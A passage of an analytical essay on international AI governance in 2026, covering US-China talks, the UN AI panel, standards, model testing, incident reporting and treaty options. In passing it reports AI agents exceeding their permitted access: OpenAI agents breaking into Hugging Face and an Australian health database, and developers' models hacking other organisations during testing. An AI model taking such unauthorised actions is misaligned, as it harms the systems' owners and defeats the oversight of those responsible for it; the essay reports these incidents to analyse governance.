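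At the Security Council that month, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology. The Irish Times took this to mean Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. In November Fu warned against technological barriers and stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A framework that reflected these objections could benefit China by weakening the case for American restrictions on its access to technology.

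China has said less about limiting its own developers. It did not sign a Norwegian and Finnish initiative, endorsed by more than 20 leaders, that calls for mandatory independent testing of frontier models and asks states to explore an institution that could "enable verification". Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Fu's September speech, mentions better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but does not mention inspections or a cap on capability.

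Chinese companies are racing too. Roussel and colleagues cite the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. This plan is not state policy, but the Chinese government would have to stop it if it accepted a moratorium. China can also support global governance without giving up much while the United States refuses to take part, so its statements of support are weak evidence of what agreements it would sign.

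The country that claims the lead is less willing than its rival to discuss restraint, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Roussel and colleagues' model. The likely reason, judging by Trump's remark, is that he expects cooperation to give the lead away, whereas in the model the leader can cooperate and keep it.

Most other governments now want to discuss AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements at the 2026 General Assembly debate raised AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. But these governments can't remove the incentive for the two states that build most frontier models to race each other.

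### The case for light governance

The best argument for light governance is that a treaty nobody can check may be worse than no treaty. In the first illustration, where the prize is 4, if Red cheats and Blue has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing, Red can expect 3.7 and Blue 0.1. Without the agreement, they would have had 1 each. A government that keeps its word but doubts that its rival will do the same has good reason not to sign. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objected to a moratorium by the United States alone partly because it would give China "an enormous advantage".

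Accountability also matters. Kratsios told other countries that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that those countries should do the same for their own people. Voters can replace a legislature that makes a bad rule, whereas changing a treaty takes the consent of many governments, some of which may benefit from the mistake. Mistakes are likely in a field that changes this fast, and delay also does harm if it holds back useful medicine or science. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms. An international licence for large training runs might protect them worldwide.

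Some of this criticism is aimed at a body the UN was not proposing. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a 2025 interview reported by Infocom that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would provide platforms for cooperation. The criticism applies better to the Norwegian and Finnish proposal of 2026, which goes further.

The main reply is that AI accidents can cross borders more easily than countries can enforce their laws abroad. On the day of Kratsios's 2026 speech, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish such an intrusion or restrict the company's business there, but it has little say over how OpenAI tests its systems in the United States. A defender of light governance could answer that American law can set the testing requirements, and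 that good laws in just two countries would cover most frontier development. But each of the two will hesitate to slow its own developers while the other's developers keep going. National regulation is therefore likely to be weakest where safety measures would slow development, even if it works well against fraud or faulty products.

The lack of good inspection methods is no reason not to develop them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in 2025 that agreements have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that this requires technical advances, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, found that prospects were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust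 over years and eventually agreed treaties with rigorous verification. Governments that wait for proof of danger may not have enough time to build that trust.

The case for light governance is therefore a strong argument against signing a treaty that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against developing ways to check compliance. States could fund that work, share warnings and agree on technical standards without giving an international body control over AI development.

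Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts a similar division, in which companies and engineers cooperate on standards and safety for commercial systems while states develop military and intelligence systems in secret. Max cites the precedent of trade and energy cooperation between the European Union and Russia, which continued for a time despite a deep security crisis. Such cooperation could support working institutions, but it would leave out the systems that probably offer the largest gains from racing alone.

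## Norms and institutions without inspection

Governments can pool scientific evidence, agree on technical standards, have national institutes test models, report accidents to each other and meet regularly, all without sending inspectors into anyone's data centres. By December 2026 a body or forum exists for each of these tasks. The United States and China stay away from many of them, which weakens testing and accident reporting far more than the pooling of scientific evidence.

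### Pooling the science

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who began three-year terms in February 2026. They summarize existing research in one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects, but don't run experiments or visit laboratories. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military AI.

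Governments do not approve the AI Panel's findings, whereas member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can blunt the wording, but a government that has accepted a sentence can hardly dismiss it afterwards. Without this step, the AI Panel can publish faster, but governments can ignore its findings more easily.

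The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Panel said that stopping the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. That is a little harsh, because the Panel named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, although it was more concerned about training methods that can give agents goals of their own.

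Tucker and colleagues also call the Panel opaque. Britain had already asked the Panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At the same meeting, the United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. They passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Less than six months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted the resolution founding the Panel without a vote.

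American opposition doesn't stop the Panel from working, because anyone can read published research. But some of the most important evidence is unpublished. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the Panel's first report, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Panel cannot make a company in either country hand over its internal test results. According to the United Nations, the Panel warns that clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on it, and scientists who have to wait for companies to publish will probably see that evidence even later.

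The report makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, told reporters that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its evidence, according to Inter Press Service. This leaves governments to turn the findings into proposals.

### Writing standards

A technical standard starts as rival proposals from companies, researchers and national delegations, and ends as an agreed document on how to measure or build something. Nobody has to follow it until a buyer, a bank or a regulator asks for it. Companies care about standards because a recognised one brings access to markets and makes a firm "more bankable", as the head of the International Electrotechnical Commission puts it in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

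In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. A state-backed Chinese academy is now leading work on a shared testing system around the standard. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments support another ITU group, which works on verifying the identity of AI agents. The chair of an ITU cybersecurity group said the Chinese "have organized themselves" and complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

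When a leading state stays away, others still write the standards, and whoever writes a benchmark has a large say in what counts as safe. If American developers ignore these standards, they will apply mostly to models behind the frontier, but if developers adopt them to sell abroad, they will be following tests that their own government did little to design. Both outcomes are unattractive for the United States, so standards may be one of the easier areas for it to rejoin.

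Costa Rica has proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would first agree on terms, risk categories and compatible incident reports, and work towards recognising each other's tests. A developer would then not have to repeat the same test in thirty countries, and a small state could rely on test results it could not produce itself.

### Testing models

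Britain and the United States set up the first national AI safety institutes around the time of the first AI summit in 2023. A year later, ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network, which China has not joined. To test a model, an institute needs access to it, ideally before release and with some safeguards switched off. Its staff try to get the model to give dangerous help or behave dangerously, then report what they find to the developer and sometimes the public. The network lets institutes compare methods and run joint exercises, but it has no authority to demand a model from anyone.

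Access therefore depends on developers and on the governments that have power over them. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A June 2026 executive order added a framework under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the framework is voluntary and doesn't specify what the government should evaluate, and that its connection to the institute's testing is unclear.

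Foreign testers are in a weaker position. In early June 2026 the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model not released to the public. Within weeks the US Department of Commerce issued an order that, by Anthropic's description, required it to cut off all users who were not US nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled Mythos 5 and a second model for everybody, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The EU could not be sure of seeing the model even with a signed agreement and a willing developer.

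Simula reports that a Norwegian centre ran its own tests on 21 language models and, for frontier models, reviewed the safety documents that developers had published. An institute without access can find contradictions and omissions in such documents, but it cannot detect a false test result.

### Reporting incidents

Aviation became safer partly because pilots and airlines report near misses, investigators look for the cause, and every other airline learns what they found. For AI, the developer or the victim would have to report the incident, and the report would be useful for warning other developers before they repeat the mistake.

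States have not agreed on what counts as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) makes this point about the new channel between Washington and Beijing, but it applies to any reporting system. Suppose one country counts every time an agent leaves its test environment, and another counts only cases that cause damage. The first files 40 reports and the second files 3, even though agents escaped more often in the second, so anyone comparing the totals would misjudge which country was safer. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated their definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also has a classification of incidents that other governments could adopt.

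The absence of a leading AI country does the most damage to this kind of governance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. All three companies are American, so an international reporting system without the United States could not have required them to report, although foreign victims could have reported any intrusions they noticed. The companies did disclose the incidents, but a developer that expects lawsuits may disclose less in future.

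### Meetings of states

Regular meetings give officials a deadline for finishing a text. The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration that was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

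At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, more than 80 states discussed AI in warfare, and 35 of them endorsed a declaration of principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and proper testing. The United States and China did not endorse it. About 60 states, including the United States, had supported a looser text in 2024. Support fell as the commitments became more concrete, even though the declaration was not binding. No UN body makes up for this, because the General Assembly limited both the Panel and the UN's annual meeting on AI to civilian uses.

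That meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The White House sent a senior adviser. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against reducing the event to two days of scripted national statements. This was hard to avoid because the General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to two days a year.

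The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs found agreement: AI holds great promise, poorer countries lack the means to share in it, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these points would restrict what developers do. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few data centres may reasonably worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it, so even a well-attended Dialogue may barely address frontier models.

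The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched the same month, has an even lighter task. It aims to widen access for the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it cannot make rules. Its roughly 44 members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from the US or Chinese governments. Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it has no members from universities or civil society.

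### The Norwegian and Finnish call

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. It appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides the Nordic and Baltic signatories, they included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

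The call has three demands. Companies should adopt "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI passes certain "capability thresholds".

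Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, but the text says only that it would "enable" verification. That could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for national institutes to use. The power to convene states seems the most original part. Once a model passed an agreed level of ability, governments would have to meet, though they would not have to decide anything. Someone would still have to define the thresholds and find out when a company had crossed one, which the company could easily know months before anyone else.

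The first demand also has gaps. A company can promise to test its models, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the call doesn't ask governments to pass one. Testing before deployment also comes too late for some dangers, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation when they did so. The call doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it also creates no agency and binds nobody.

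AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks the approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He adds that the EU and the United States could already hold them liable under existing laws. He is right about the delay. Existing law would work well against a company that had broken into someone's computers, but it would not help much against a danger that no legislature has foreseen. Governments could also enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

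France produced its own text seven weeks later. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. They agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, and some evaluation results are to go into a public directory. The text sets no timetable or penalty, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

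Only six states signed at the launch in Paris: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the September call, so France was the only new government, though new companies also signed. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of the main developers, had asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With a few weeks left, governments are far from agreement.

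### A treaty first, the limits later

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a more gradual route in September 2026. According to The Irish Times, he asked the General Assembly to consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", along the lines of the UN's approach to climate change.

A framework convention is a treaty that leaves out most of the difficult parts. It states an aim, defines terms, sets up a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, and usually obliges members to share information. Its members then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific limits, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. A government can join the convention before anyone knows what the limits will be, and can remain a member without ever accepting one.

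The method worked very well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) required little more than research and cooperation. Two years later states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals and entered into force in 1989. Its members can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list without negotiating a new treaty. Every UN member has since joined, and production of the listed chemicals has almost ended.

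The climate treaties followed the same plan with much less success. States adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries, in 1997. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1992. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the framework convention.

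AI resembles the ozone problem in one important way. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, just as a few chemical firms made most of the ozone-depleting gases. But those firms could develop substitutes, and the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that is equally profitable and clearly safe. As with fossil fuels, governments expect much of their future growth to depend on AI, and the country with the most frontier AI opposes limits on it. The climate record therefore looks like the better guide for now. That could change if developers found a way to make powerful models safe at little cost, since a protocol could then require it without anyone having to give up much.

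The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it. The convention requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. It has a conference of the parties but no inspectors. Its duties are binding but so general that breaches would be hard to prove, and it does not limit how capable a model may be. A protocol on frontier models could in principle add such a limit, but China has not signed the convention and is unlikely to start with a treaty from a European human-rights body.

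### One body or many

The present arrangement requires governments to keep up with several separate initiatives. In 2026, for example, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, and took a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. Each has its own meetings and drafts. Only a large foreign ministry can follow them all, so a small one has to choose which to follow and may choose badly.

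A single central body would spare small states much of this effort. It could maintain one definition of an incident and one set of thresholds, and a government that disliked its rules could not simply move to a friendlier forum. China and the United States have both built their own forums. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that this body and Pax Silica would split the debate into two camps. The split is incomplete, since Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica and then signed a call that Washington rejects.

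The case for many bodies starts with the difficulty of building a single universal one. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", and that nobody could build the UN again today. A universal body would probably get every country to join only by requiring very little of them. If its founders chose the wrong design, members would have to agree again to change it, whereas a smaller group can fail without disrupting the others. Different problems may also need different members. Child safety concerns every country, while a rule on the largest training runs needs only a few countries at first.

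Much of the disagreement is about whether separate bodies can share their work. Overlap wastes some money and time but does little harm if they use the same definitions and accept each other's tests. Otherwise, a developer can choose the easiest test and a government can join the group with the weakest requirements. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report thought the UN's most plausible role was to conduct an orchestra of existing institutions. This seems the best available option while the leading states reject a central authority, and Costa Rica's short list would be a sensible way to begin. Such coordination would not be enough to limit frontier models, which requires the same few states to negotiate together and agree on one threshold.

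### Weak or already capable?

The five tests give a fairly clear result for December 2026.

| Test | What exists | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Binding obligation | The Council of Europe convention, in general terms; otherwise declarations | Low |
| Leading AI states | Both endorsed the New Delhi text; neither signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Paris Call or the 2026 military declaration | Low |
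| Flow of information | Panel reports, voluntary testing agreements, scattered incident reports | Low to moderate |
| Verification | Tests by national institutes, with the developer's consent | Very low |
| Enforcement | Bad publicity | Low |

The EU's AI Act is the main reason to rate international AI governance more highly. It binds developers that sell in the EU's 27 countries, wherever those developers are based, and it carries fines. But it is the law of one region, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

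Governance is arguably already capable by the looser wording of the 2022 survey, which describes the middle level as stronger norms and consolidating institutions. Almost none of these bodies existed in 2022, and 117 states voted for the Panel's members. But the institutions have consolidated less than their growing number suggests. The Panel and the Dialogue have to rely on the UN's existing resources and donations for their secretariat, and the General Assembly can decide whether to continue them at its session beginning in September 2027. Support from most countries also gives these efforts less influence than it seems to, because the 20 countries behind the September call and the whole EU together have at most the 10 per cent of leading supercomputing power that the Panel does not attribute to the United States or China.

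Governance is therefore still weak, though closer to capable than when Kilian and colleagues ran their survey. Two processes could change that in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and its co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" among governments on what to govern first. Britain holds the G20 presidency that year and plans to put AI at the forefront of the group, which includes both the United States and China. If either process produced a common definition of a serious incident, and both countries agreed to report incidents under it, the marks for information and for the leading states would both rise.

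## What the United States and China can settle between themselves

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier models even if nobody else signed it. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents to each other. Neither published any limit on what its developers may build, and the channel was not yet working in mid-November.

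### Why two might agree where 193 could not

Two governments can agree more easily than twenty, because each extra party to a negotiation can refuse. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a particular limit on AI, the chance that all would accept it would be 81 per cent with two states and 12 per cent with twenty. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real governments influence each other and a treaty can go ahead without the ones that refuse. The United States and China also bargain over tariffs and farm exports, so they can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

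A pact between the United States and China would also address what each fears most, the other's progress in AI. A promise from Norway or Kenya would not reassure Washington about China.

It would leave gaps, though. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can download and run them. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that developers can then see much less of how people use or misuse their systems. A group in a third country could modify such a model and cause an accident that neither government knew about. The victim may also be in a third country, as happened when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics.

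### The talks of 2026

The two governments already had one understanding about AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position China had never stated before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reports agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. A week later, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, the United States had made no similar announcement. Trump did tell reporters that he and Xi had discussed shared safety standards.

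China had a practical reason to be interested. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the visit, Lizzi Lee attributes some of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Chinese officials first suspected hype, then worried that American firms would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

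Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with the year's most solid result, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the two texts. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

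They also differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced an agreement between the two sides to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The choice of term hardly matters, but the exchange shows that an American account of an agreement can claim much more than the Chinese one.

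Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that, in addition to the eight outcomes, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The article does not connect the memorandum with AI.

Trump did not want to go further at that stage. Before meeting Xi, he wrote that he would like to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*.

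Two months later, however, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He told reporters this on 20 November, the day after the two met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the day of the meeting, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

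The other result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second is much weaker, since a general could order an attack and let drones choose every target. But an officer who approved hundreds of targets without reading the list would satisfy even the first version.

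China's official account includes neither result. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report adds that they will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. The understanding Bessent described may still exist, since it would be a natural extension of the one from 2024. But the United States would have weak grounds for accusing China of breaking a promise that only the American side has described.

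| Meeting | In official texts | In remarks by American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announces an AI dialogue, with no date | Trump mentions shared safety standards |
| Washington, September | Both announce the dialogue and the incident channel | Trump prefers to leave AI as it is |
| Shenzhen, November | China reports Xi's call for communication and human control | Trump announces "joint guardrails"; Bessent describes the military understanding |

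Little has become public since. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

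### How a warning would travel

An incident channel needs a threshold for what officials should report, a duty on companies to inform their own government, a message, and a response.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests reporting when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian health portal had been Chinese, Triolo's rule would have required a warning, but a serious-harm threshold might not have, since the agent got in without causing obvious damage. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop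 reading them, while a high one could delay the warning until after serious harm has occurred.

Governments can share only what they know, and the United States has a larger gap in its reporting laws than China. According to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Some states have reporting laws. The White House has a safety accord with the main developers, but it sets no deadline for telling a regulator about an incident. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that in December the companies accepted dates for hiring outside auditors and setting minimum technical controls, but it lists no date for reporting incidents to the government.

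China's government has ample power to make companies disclose information, but it has divided that power among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin add that some of these agencies lack technical skill, and that many of the people with that skill work at private institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's best models. So an American official might never hear about an accident, while a Chinese official might hear about it but not understand how serious it was.

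The missing duty also affects how far anyone can trust the messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China finds American agents inside a power company's network and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose too that Washington reports every accident, and that it covers half of its deliberate intrusions with a false accident report. If China receives a report, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 per cent.

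If American companies tell Washington about only half of their accidents, Washington is as likely to call after an attack as after an accident. Beijing's estimate then stays at 30 per cent whether or not Washington calls, so the channel is useless. It would be worse if Beijing wrongly believed that companies reported every accident, because Beijing would then treat any accident without a call as an attack.

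A message is more convincing if the other side can check it. Washington could send the internet addresses the agents were using, or the command that stops them, and Chinese engineers could confirm either within minutes. But technical details can reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

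Someone also has to act on the alert. The sender might promise to shut down the agents, and the receiver might hold off retaliation for a few hours while its staff investigate. If the incident involved the command of nuclear weapons, both leaders should hear about it quickly, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA.

| Part | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | No public definition of an incident |
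| Duty on companies | No specific federal duty in the United States; broad but divided powers in China |
| Message | Senior officials contact each other directly; no public word on permanent staff |
| Response | No public procedure |

None of the four was in place, at least in public. Bessent and He had discussed the emergency mechanism, but it was not yet operational, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports the same about staffing and what would follow an alert. The two governments may have settled more in private, but American companies can't follow a reporting rule they haven't seen.

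### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Commentators often compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text leaves less room for misunderstanding.

The 1963 hotline agreement did not define a nuclear incident and left it to the leaders to decide when to write. The Tribune is therefore only partly right to argue that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. In June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were on their way to investigate and had no other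 purpose. He knew that the Soviet navy would see the planes and might draw the wrong conclusion.

A channel for routine AI accidents needs a threshold for when to use it, because junior staff must be able to use it at any hour. A hotline for leaders can work without one because so few people use it, and only in emergencies. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union is therefore a better precedent than the hotline. It set a threshold by requiring each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement did not need to impose duties on companies because the weapons belonged to the states.

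The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other. They had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding, and practising attacks on each other. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships. The two navies also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. Neither navy had to give up any ships, and no inspectors were needed because captains could see whether the other side was aiming guns at them.

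An equivalent for AI might forbid developers from testing hacking agents on systems connected to the other country's hospitals or power grid, and require notice of large exercises. But breaches would be much harder to notice, because the owner of a hacked computer may not know whether the intruder was an AI system, let alone whose it was.

China and the United States already have naval rules of this kind. Their militaries reviewed them in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such contacts have often failed when relations were tense. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February, its defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If Beijing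 treats an AI channel as a favour it can withdraw, it may close the channel when both sides most need it.

### A first step, or a way of managing rivalry?

A working incident channel needs shared definitions, companies that report to officials, and technical staff in each capital who know their counterparts. People who see the channel as a first step can argue that it would force both governments to build these things, which a verified limit on AI also needs. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could help because governments can hardly agree on a limit to what models may do unless they can measure it in the same way.

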